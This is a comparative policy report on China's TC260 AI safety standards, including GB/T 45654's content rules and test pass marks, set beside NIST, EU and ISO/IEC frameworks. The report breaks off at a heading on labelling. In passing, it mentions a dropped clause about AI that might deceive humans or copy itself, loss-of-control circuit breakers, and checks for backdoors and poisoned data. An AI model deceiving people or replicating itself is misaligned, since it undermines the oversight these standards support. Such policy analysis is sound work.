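# China's TC260 AI safety standards compared with those of NIST, the EU and ISO/IEC

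## Who writes these AI safety standards, and what has each body published?

AI safety standards set out the risks that people who build or run AI systems should look for and the measures they should take against them. Some give general advice, while others set requirements precise enough for an assessor to check one at a time. China's best-known standards come from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China. Its counterparts elsewhere are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC; and SC 42, the AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together.

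Companies help write, or at least comment on, the documents of all four bodies. But the bodies answer to very different authorities, and their documents differ in type as well as content.

### TC260 and the regulator behind it

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which approves national standards. The SAC has been part of the State Administration for Market Regulation since 2018. But on AI, TC260 takes its lead from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and AI regulator. The CAC is both a Communist Party office and a state office, and its website carries both names. TC260 organised the drafting of its newest general guidance document on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026),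 under the CAC's guidance, according to the document's preface.

A mix of state institutes and firms does the drafting. CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, organised the second version of the framework in 2025 and brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The official notice for the third version, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives TC260 itself as the organiser and names two participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technical Support Center. The notice does not name CNCERT/CC, but its list is open-ended, and the centre is still one of three lead drafters of a planned mandatory standard on AI agents, the programs that carry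 out tasks by operating other software.

Companies also help draft TC260's standards. The drafters of GB/T 45654, the 2025 national standard of basic safety requirements for generative AI services, include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all offer such services. Since the spring of 2026 TC260 has also had a working group dedicated to AI, WG9, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* puts WG9's membership at 89 organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project partly funded by the European Commission and the European standards organisations. It interprets the foreign companies' membership as a sign of growing international engagement. That may be right, but membership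 shows that these companies have access to the group and is little evidence of how much they influence its work.

Standards bodies everywhere normally include firms with a stake in the outcome, but TC260 is unusual in how closely the regulator is involved. The CAC guides the drafting, one of its centres takes part, and the CAC then runs the filing procedure in which generative AI services are assessed before they open to the public.

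### Frameworks, guides and national standards

TC260's documents vary widely in authority, and their titles don't reliably show it. National standards are labelled GB (*guobiao*) if mandatory and GB/T if recommended. SAC must approve a project before TC260 can create either kind, and it approved the agent standard project in July 2026. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that SAC issued the formal plan, with the CAC in charge and three lead drafters: the state-owned carrier China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and CNCERT/CC. CESI is also TC260's secretariat.

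TC260 can also publish other papers in its own name. A technical document may work as a trial run for a national standard. TC260-003 of February 2024, for example, listed detailed requirements for generative AI services, and GB/T 45654 took over its subject the following year. A practice guide is narrower and quicker to produce. The secretariat drafts it and invites comments under the committee's own rules. TC260's *关于对《网络安全标识 消费类智能门锁安全要求》等3项网络安全标准实践指南公开征求意见的通知* (2026), a notice of 20 November, gave the public one month to respond to three such drafts. They cover smart door locks, smart speakers and children's smartwatches, so they belong to China's new cybersecurity label for consumer devices, not its AI safety rules.

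Guides can also become standards. In March 2026 the secretariat published a draft guide on home cameras, intended as the testing basis for the same label. SESEC reported that within weeks a working group was discussing a national standard based on it.

Unlike the other documents, a framework surveys risks and recommends responses, and a laboratory could not use it to pass or fail a product. Its formal category is somewhat unclear. The CAC classed the 2025 version as a TC260 technical document when announcing it. But in January 2025, SESEC counted only one technical document among TC260's published AI work, alongside 12 recommended standards and three guides, although both TC260-003 and the first framework had already been published.

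### TC260's AI documents since 2024

| Date | Document | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260-003, basic requirements for generative AI services | Technical document | GB/T 45654 now covers its subject |
| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Framework | Earlier version |
| January 2025 | AI Safety Standards System 1.0 | Plan for future standards | Published as a draft for comment |
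| February 2025 | GB 45438, labelling of AI-generated content | Mandatory standard | In force since September 2025 |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654, basic safety requirements for generative AI services | Recommended standard | In force since November 2025 |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Framework | Earlier version |
| July 2026 | Basic security requirements for AI agent applications | Mandatory standard | Approved as a project, not yet in force |
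| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Framework | Current version, non-binding |

The detailed requirements came before the general framework, probably because they were needed to support a regulation already in force. China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and more than a year later SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) still found too few technical standards to support them. It matched individual standards projects to articles of the measures: rules on training data to Article 7, data annotation to Article 8, labelling to Article 12, and the project that became GB/T 45654 to Article 17, on filing.

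Framework 1.0 then set out the risks, and the draft Standards System used them as the basis for a work programme. At the end of 2024 the programme had 43 current and planned projects in five groups, ranging from basic terms to specific products. An annex to the January 2025 draft links the standards to the framework's risks, so readers can check each against the other for gaps.

The framework has grown each year. Version 2.0 kept the structure of the first, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that it refined the classes of risk and introduced principles for grading them. Geopolitechs likened the change to moving from a declaration to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures covering research, deployment, operation and use.

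Version 3.0 still classifies risks, then sets out technical measures to address them and governance measures to support those. Its most visible addition is an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices together. In the preface, TC260 attributes the new emphasis to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and to signs that models are improving themselves at an accelerating rate, which it thinks calls for vigilance. Sheehan and Singer's 2025 analysis covers version 2.0, so their findings apply to version 3.0 only where TC260 kept the wording or the substance.

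None of the three versions is binding. However, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the third a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

WG9 is also working on two mandatory standards, one for AI agents and one for AI services that imitate a human companion or personality. The CAC issued its regulation on companion services in April 2026, and the group's leaders expect the matching standard to be approved in April 2027. The agent standard is more contested. Its proposed contents include limits on system permissions and tool use, human intervention in high-risk operations, logging and an emergency shutdown. SAC approved the project over objections from some of the parties consulted, who said that "intelligent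 agent" has no settled definition yet and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology.

WG9 is also developing recommended standards for particular sectors. It met in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, and Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that drafts for six fields would soon go out for public comment.

China has begun to make binding AI law while continuing its yearly framework updates. In September 2025, Geopolitechs reasonably described the CAC as in no hurry to make such law and content to keep its influence through the updates, but that description is now out of date.

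### NIST, JTC 21 and SC 42

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce. Congress directed it to produce a risk framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the work. NIST wrote the framework with outside input from a request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), usually shortened to AI RMF, is voluntary and not specific to any sector. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to twelve risk areas of generative AI.

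Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still current, although NIST says on the framework's web page that a revision is under way. The revision is partly political, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Governments outside China also have views on what a technical document should mention, though removing topics from voluntary guidance is a much lighter intervention than deciding what a chatbot may tell its users.

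In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a further profile, on critical infrastructure. The agency has renamed its AI topic page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, lists the AI RMF under its old name.

JTC 21 works to order. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and the experts on their joint committee come through those bodies, many of them from companies. In May 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a bill, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects:

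- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a product reaches the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements

The Commission can then cite a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonized standard and gives companies that follow it a legal advantage. Until it is cited, a text is a draft or an ordinary voluntary standard.

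No government oversees SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, with SAC voting for China and the American National Standards Institute voting for the United States. Its most important publications for a comparison with TC260 are ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001.

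China actively helps write international AI standards. Its market regulator says the country has led the development of 78 of them, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of those, 29 are general and 49 are for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator is counting its own work, and Xinhua does not break the total down by organisation, so the figure should not be taken as a count of China's work in SC 42. The regulator also cites a guideline on generative AI risks that China developed with several other countries, and describes it as the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI.

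### What to compare with what

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translations of the same title can differ without either being wrong. TC260 titled its own English version of its first framework *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but three months after its release SESEC called it the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework". *Anquan* is also part of the Chinese term for "cybersecurity" in TC260's name, and it extends to content security, which means excluding prohibited material from training data and model outputs. English readers therefore cannot tell from "safety" or "security" in a title whether the document is about accidents or hackers.

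The type of document also matters when comparing these standards. Framework 3.0 is most comparable to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, since all three are guidance on finding and treating risks. GB/T 45654 is most comparable to the standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act. It can also be compared with ISO/IEC 42001, with some care, because a 42001 auditor examines how an organisation runs its AI work, while a GB/T 45654 assessor examines training data and the model's answers.

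NIST has published no real equivalent of GB/T 45654. Its Generative AI Profile suggests actions, but companies don't pass or fail it. Comparing GB/T 45654 with the AI RMF makes China look strict and the United States vague, but much of the gap exists only because the Chinese standard is a test and the AI RMF is guidance. Comparing Framework 3.0 alone with the European standards has the opposite effect, making Chinese regulation look far more lenient than it is.

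## How alike are the four methods of managing AI risk?

All four bodies expect an organisation to look for risks, judge how serious they are, respond to them and keep checking. They differ more on whose losses count as a risk and who decides how much risk is acceptable.

This section uses Framework 2.0 for China, although version 3.0 has since replaced it, because TC260 wrote its drafts on applying and grading AI risk while 2.0 was current. Version 3.0 keeps the same three classes of risk, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

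### The parts of Framework 2.0

Framework 2.0 opens with five principles. Four come from version 1.0: be open to innovation but prudent about safety, adjust quickly as risks change, combine technical and managerial measures, and cooperate internationally. Version 2.0 added the fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, as Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

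The risks fall into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as false statements by a model or poisoned training data. Application risks come from its use, for example when staff type business secrets into a chatbot. Derivative risks are the wider effects of mass adoption, including lost jobs and pressure on electricity and water supplies.

The third class, derivative risks, was new in version 2.0, as SESEC reports. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but TC260's own English text of that version lists 26 risks in only two classes, 13 inherent and 13 from applications. Some risks in the third class were already in version 1.0, which covered upheaval in employment and AI seizing control from humans under "ethical risks" of applications. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, so TC260 seems to have re-sorted and expanded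 existing entries more than it added new ones.

TC260 then pairs risks with technical countermeasures and adds governance measures such as ethics reviews and shared risk databases. Version 1.0 gave separate practical guidance to model developers, service providers and two groups of users, whereas version 2.0 organises it by life-cycle stage. Under version 2.0, for example, developers should be able to roll back to an earlier version of a model, and those deploying it should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities.

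Version 2.0 has five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where and how widely people use the system, and on how intelligent it is. Version 1.0 only mentioned grading AI systems and had no scale for risks.

### Matching the steps

NIST's four functions include many of the same steps. Govern covers setting policies and responsibilities, and Map covers working out the context and who could be affected. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding which to treat first and how. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the functions as iterative, so an organisation returns to them throughout a system's life.

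ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. An organisation using it sets its scope and criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, with monitoring, consultation and record-keeping throughout. ISO/IEC 42001 places that cycle within a management system. By Dhiman's count, it has 38 controls under nine objectives, plus an annex of AI-specific risk sources such as model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

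Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. It requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of data gathered after sale, and adopt measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. JTC 21 is drafting a standard for this article, prEN 18228, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 23894, which starts from an organisation's objectives rather than from harm to the people the Act protects.

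| Step | TC260 | NIST | ISO/IEC | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules and roles | Principles and governance measures | Govern | Leadership and policy (42001) | Mostly in the Act's quality management article, not Article 9 |
| Find risks | Three classes | Map | Identification | Known and foreseeable risks |
| Judge them | Five grades | Measure, without fixed tiers | Analysis, then evaluation against the organisation's criteria | Estimation, after the law has set the category |
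| Act | Paired countermeasures | Manage | Treatment and controls | Measures leaving acceptable residual risk |
| Check again | Life-cycle guidance | Measure and Manage | Monitoring, audit and review | Data gathered after sale |

Part of this resemblance comes from borrowing. In January 2026 the committee's secretariat issued *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications in any sector. It divides an application's life into planning, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation and evaluation, and retirement. These stages are almost the same as those in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI concepts. The guide lists that standard and ISO/IEC 42001 among its references, and takes its definition of an AI application from an ISO/IEC text.

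The categories of risk match less well than the steps. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for AI audits, sorts risks by the kind of harm, while TC260 sorts them by source. The Eticas taxonomy could match TC260's categories to only four of its own. The risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile, which include data privacy, harmful bias and intellectual property, aren't sorted by source either. The final version of the profile has twelve risks and a little over 200 suggested actions. The figures in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), thirteen risks and over 400 actions, fit NIST's April 2024 draft.

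Some parts of each method have no real counterpart in the others. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software as an AI safety risk. It also lists "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to shape public opinion and interfere in other countries. NIST includes supply chains and false information but does not describe them in those terms. TC260's draft guide also encourages operators to arrange unconditional relief for people seriously injured by an AI application, before anyone has settled who was at fault. TC260's framework has no equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001's certifiable management system or the right to an explanation that the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions.

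### Whose risk counts

ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. A hospital's objectives would normally include keeping patients safe, but they also include staying within budget and avoiding bad publicity. ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this focus on the organisation by requiring it to assess a system's impact on individuals and society where that impact could be high.

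NIST, the EU and TC260's latest grading draft all combine the probability of harm with its severity, but they differ on which harms they count. NIST counts harm to people, to organisations, and to wider systems such as the economy and the environment. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so damage to the provider's reputation doesn't count.

TC260 also considers risks to the state. In version 1.0 it promised timely action on risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe individuals' rights, in that order. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by Jiang, says version 2.0 is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

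*Bounding the Black Box* argues that Chinese risk classification depends mainly on a system's power to shape political discourse, not on harm to individual rights. This fairly describes the binding regulations it cites, which require security assessments for services able to influence public opinion, but it fits TC260's framework much less well. Only a few of the 26 risks in version 1.0 are about political influence, and most of the rest, from data leaks to unreliable output, would be familiar to an engineer using NIST's framework.

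### Who decides how serious a risk is

TC260 is turning its five grades into a national standard. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes the draft that the secretariat published on 15 July 2026. A developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario (such as healthcare or finance), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its capability. It then judges the probability and severity of each risk. The strictest result sets the grade for the whole application, so a low privacy risk can't offset a high physical safety risk.

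Scale of use is one of the three factors in Framework 2.0 but not one of the draft's three dimensions, although it could still affect severity. The five risk domains in the draft's appendix (cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics) also look more like the application risks of version 1.0 than the three classes of 2.0. TC260 hasn't settled on one way of sorting risks, so any fixed crosswalk to its categories could easily become outdated.

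China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and infers that TC260 wanted an unusually long consultation. The year is almost certainly a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is sixty days after 15 July 2026, and sixty days is a normal comment period for a Chinese national standard.

Under the January guide, also still a draft, an application's grade would set the minimum level of safety maturity for everyone who builds or runs it. Each party's safety capability would be assessed, and any party that fell short would have to improve or be replaced. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that version 3.0 puts more weight on matching measures to grades. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But grades are of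 little use unless the things they depend on can be tested reliably, and a CAC official told CCTV that routine professional testing for poisoned data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails still had gaps.

NIST has no fixed tiers and leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. ISO/IEC similarly lets each organisation write its own risk criteria. In the EU, a system's legal category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list set by the legislature. Dhiman calls this approach largely static and notes that critics say it can misjudge the actual risk. The Chinese draft falls between these approaches because all companies use the same scale, but each does the initial grading itself.

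### A hospital chatbot under each method

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website. Patients describe their symptoms, and it advises them to go to the emergency department, book an appointment or rest at home. A software company built the chatbot on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Under TC260's drafts, the hospital would first ask whether it needs the chatbot at all. It would then list inherent risks, such as invented medical facts; application risks, such as leaked health records; and derivative risks, such as patients growing too dependent on the chatbot. If it judged the privacy risk moderate but the risk of missing a heart attack major, the whole application would count as major. The hospital and the software company would both need a matching level of maturity. They would name a person with primary responsibility, plan for an emergency shutdown,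 test before launch, and test again at least once a year. If the hospital significantly changed how it used the chatbot and the original safety design no longer worked, they might have to return to the planning stage. In July 2026, TC260 began recruiting drafters of more specific guidance for sectors including healthcare.

Under NIST's framework, the hospital would map who might use the chatbot, including children and people who describe symptoms in a second language. It would measure how often the chatbot missed emergencies, and whether it missed more for some groups than others. The hospital would then decide for itself whether, say, one missed emergency in a thousand was tolerable, because NIST doesn't set a numerical limit or provide a risk grade.

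Under ISO/IEC 23894, the hospital would run similar tests, but it would write the criteria before evaluating the results and would weigh lawsuits and costs alongside patients' health. If the hospital sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the auditor would check that it had assessed the impact on patients and followed its own process, so two certified hospitals could accept quite different error rates.

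Under EU law, the chatbot's classification depends first on what it is for. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and software that informs diagnosis can also become high-risk through the medical device rules. If the chatbot only gave out visiting hours, the main duty would be to tell patients they were talking to a machine. If it did triage, the software company would have the Article 9 duties, which include considering effects on children and other vulnerable people, and the hospital would have separate duties as the user. The chatbot would still be high-risk even if the hospital decided that its own tolerance for risk was high.

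A competent team would probably run the same test under all four methods, comparing the chatbot's advice with doctors' advice on a large set of cases. The methods would differ in who could declare the result good enough.

### Weapons, loss of control and open-weight models

TC260 covers catastrophic risk in more detail in version 2.0, but the material is less new than some accounts suggest. Sheehan and Singer highlight version 2.0's warning that terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI systems, including those that look up outside documents, and its advice to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. Version 1.0 already contained that advice in nearly the same words, and also said AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design such weapons.

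The treatment of loss of control changed more. Version 1.0 listed it last among the risks. Version 2.0 made preventing it a principle, called in an appendix for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The January guide extends the idea to ordinary applications, whose operators should plan for one-click human takeover.

NIST names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one of its twelve generative AI risks. Loss of control isn't on that list, though the AI RMF asks organisations to be able to switch off a system that behaves outside its intended use. The two ISO/IEC standards leave organisations to identify such dangers themselves.

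The closest European match is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which is not a harmonized standard. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. It applies to the most capable models and names four risks that their developers must always assess: the kinds of weapons on NIST's list, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must define in advance the level of risk they would consider unacceptable. TC260's framework has no equivalent threshold for models because TC260 grades applications.

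The Chinese text is weakest on open-weight models. Version 2.0 lists the risks that flaws in a base model will spread to everything built on it and that criminals will find it easier to train malicious models. The only countermeasure, as Sheehan and Singer point out, is a call to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which does nothing about the criminals. EU law exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

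### Shared substance or shared vocabulary?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison of American and Chinese documents. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance approach discussed. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

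| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity | External audits, licensing and registration, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilots and testbeds |

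The two countries' documents thus overlapped more on the risks than on how to manage them, and risk assessment was among the weak matches. However, the study finished before TC260 published even the first version of its framework, so it can't show how close the newer documents are. Much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The grades also depended on judgement. Two of the researchers rated each topic and settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating a statistical measure of agreement.

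The resemblance is arguably mostly in vocabulary. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluators tended to treat dangerous chemicals as a type of prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. The test in the American order was whether AI makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. A model that refuses to print a recipe could pass the Chinese test but fail the American one by helping with the surrounding steps. TC260 also added chemical and biological weapons to a draft of its generative AI requirements in 2024, then removed them from a later draft. Dhiman makes a related objection to crosswalks between the Western and international texts, arguing that matching clauses can hide differences in legal status, scope and the definition of risk.

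The four methods are alike mainly in procedure. TC260 borrowed its life-cycle stages and some definitions from ISO/IEC, and in its draft guide it asks for much the same evidence as the other bodies do, such as test results, monitoring records and plans for shutting a system down. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in an official commentary that version 2.0 also follows international practice on labelling AI-generated content. Hong has an interest in presenting China as cooperative, but the borrowing is visible in the documents. A company could reuse much of its testing and paperwork from one method in another, but it would have to rank the risks again because the four bodies don't agree on whose harm matters or who may accept it.

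## What do China's content and political requirements demand, and what do the others ask?

Under the NIST or ISO/IEC guidance, the hospital in the example above could largely choose which harms to test its chatbot for. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has much less choice. GB/T 45654 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) lists 31 risks and sets numerical pass marks for the training data and the chatbot's answers. TC260 wrote it mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

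### The 31 risks

An appendix sorts the risks into five groups. Providers need a minimum number of test questions for each risk, and the last column shows the totals.

| Group | Risks | What it covers | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and others | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 450 |
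| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition and others | 100 |
| Rights of individuals | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 140 |
| Specialized services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 40 |

The socialist core values are the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The eight risks under that heading are more concrete. Three are threats to the state, including incitement "to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system", "harming the national image" and "undermining national unity and social stability". The other five are terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

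"National image" is especially broad, because an accurate answer about a famine or a corruption scandal could harm it. GB/T 45654 doesn't define the term. Providers write their own procedures for recognising each risk, so a cautious company has good reason to block more than the regulator would.

Most of the other risks would be familiar to a Western company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same distinction when it translated TC260's 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). CSET's introductory note describes algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as widely recognised risks, while it describes the rules on discussing China's political system and history as specific to China's censored internet.

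TC260 dropped several clauses from the 2024 document when it turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654. Those clauses told providers to guide models towards "positive" content and not to train on information that China blocks. They also asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and included the warning about chemical and biological weapons mentioned earlier. Without them, the standard is less openly ideological, but it also no longer refers to catastrophic risk.

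### What may go into the training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the provider can't use that source. The provider must check again after collection. Copyright infringement is one of the 29 risks, so a site full of pirated novels should fail even if none of the novels is political.

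The 5 percent limit on bad material applies to each source, though people often mistake it for a limit on the whole training set. A forum with 6 percent bad posts is excluded even if it would have supplied only a thousandth of the data. The provider must then filter everything it has collected from the allowed sources, and the combined data must pass stricter tests. At least 96 percent must be clean in a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of media, and at least 98 percent in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data.

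Providers that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but TC260 sets no ratio. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The remaining data rules are mostly about consent and quality control. For example, providers need people's consent to train on their personal information, and the person who labels data for a task can't also review it.

### Testing the answers

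To prepare for the tests, a provider builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of questions, updated monthly. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers. The second has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 it should answer.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
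| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The main text of GB/T 45654 sets the 90 percent threshold. An appendix of reference methods gives the sample sizes, refusal limits and question bank sizes.

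Each risk in the first two groups, values and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider chooses the subjects of the other 870. The first two groups make up 850 of the 1,130 (75 percent), but that share overstates how political the test is, since 450 of those questions are about discrimination, which NIST and the EU also care about. The three risks that protect the state need only 150 questions, or 13 percent of the 1,130, although assessors could also apply "false and harmful information" to politics.

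The 90 percent pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on health discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. A model that gave a discriminatory answer to all 25 and answered everything else well would score about 97.5 percent. If it failed every question on four risks of that size, it would still score about 90 percent. Privacy might have only 20 questions in the bank, or about ten in the sample, so a model that violated someone's privacy every time would lose about one percentage point.

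The refusal test only partly closes this gap. It requires at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but none on privacy, intellectual property or medical accuracy. A sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would include about 12 questions on a risk with the minimum of 20, and the model may answer up to 15 questions that it should have refused. The written pass marks would therefore let a model answer every question inciting separatism and still pass, provided it did well on the rest, though CAC officials may well be stricter in the filing procedure, where these tests are used. The pass marks also give a crude insult about someone's job the same weight as medical advice that could be fatal.

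### Questions a chatbot has to answer

TC260 requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce prohibited material, and to answer everything else. This stops a provider from easily passing the other tests with a model that refuses to discuss China at all. The bank of questions that models must answer has to cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each topic needs at least 20 questions, so these 13 topics account for at least 260 of the bank's 500.

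GB/T 45654 gives no reason for this rule. One reason is probably usefulness, since a chatbot that won't discuss Chinese history is a poor product for schools or tourists. The state also has an interest in chatbots explaining its account of the political system well, which they can't do if they refuse to answer. Answers must still avoid the 31 risks, so the rule limits blanket refusals without allowing the model to criticise freely. The provider of a specialised model, such as one for engineers, can leave out irrelevant topics but must then add them to the questions the model refuses.

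The rules for running the service also go beyond politics. Providers must check their models for backdoors and let parents limit children's use. They must give users a way to stop the company training on what they type, which users should be able to reach in four clicks or fewer. But providers must also screen what users type and tell them that repeated prohibited input can lead to suspension. Even a model that runs on a phone needs a keyword filter and a log of safety events.

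### What NIST, the EU and SC 42 ask about content

NIST's Generative AI Profile covers many of the same risks. Its risk areas include harmful bias, violent or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, and "information integrity", which covers whether people can tell fact from opinion or fiction and the use of AI in disinformation campaigns. An American company following the profile might well test for racist answers with questions similar to a Chinese company's, but it would not test for true statements that embarrass the government, because national image is not one of NIST's risk areas.

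The EU restricts certain uses of AI more than it restricts opinions. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Providers of high-risk systems must consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so excessive blocking could itself count as a harm. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't high-risk, and the Act doesn't list views they must avoid. Some member states ban particular speech, such as Holocaust denial in Germany, but through general law rather than AI standards.

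SC 42's standards don't forbid any views either. A Chinese company could write the 31 risks into its own policies and still earn ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so two companies whose chatbots give opposite answers about Taiwan could both be certified.

### Labels on AI-generated content

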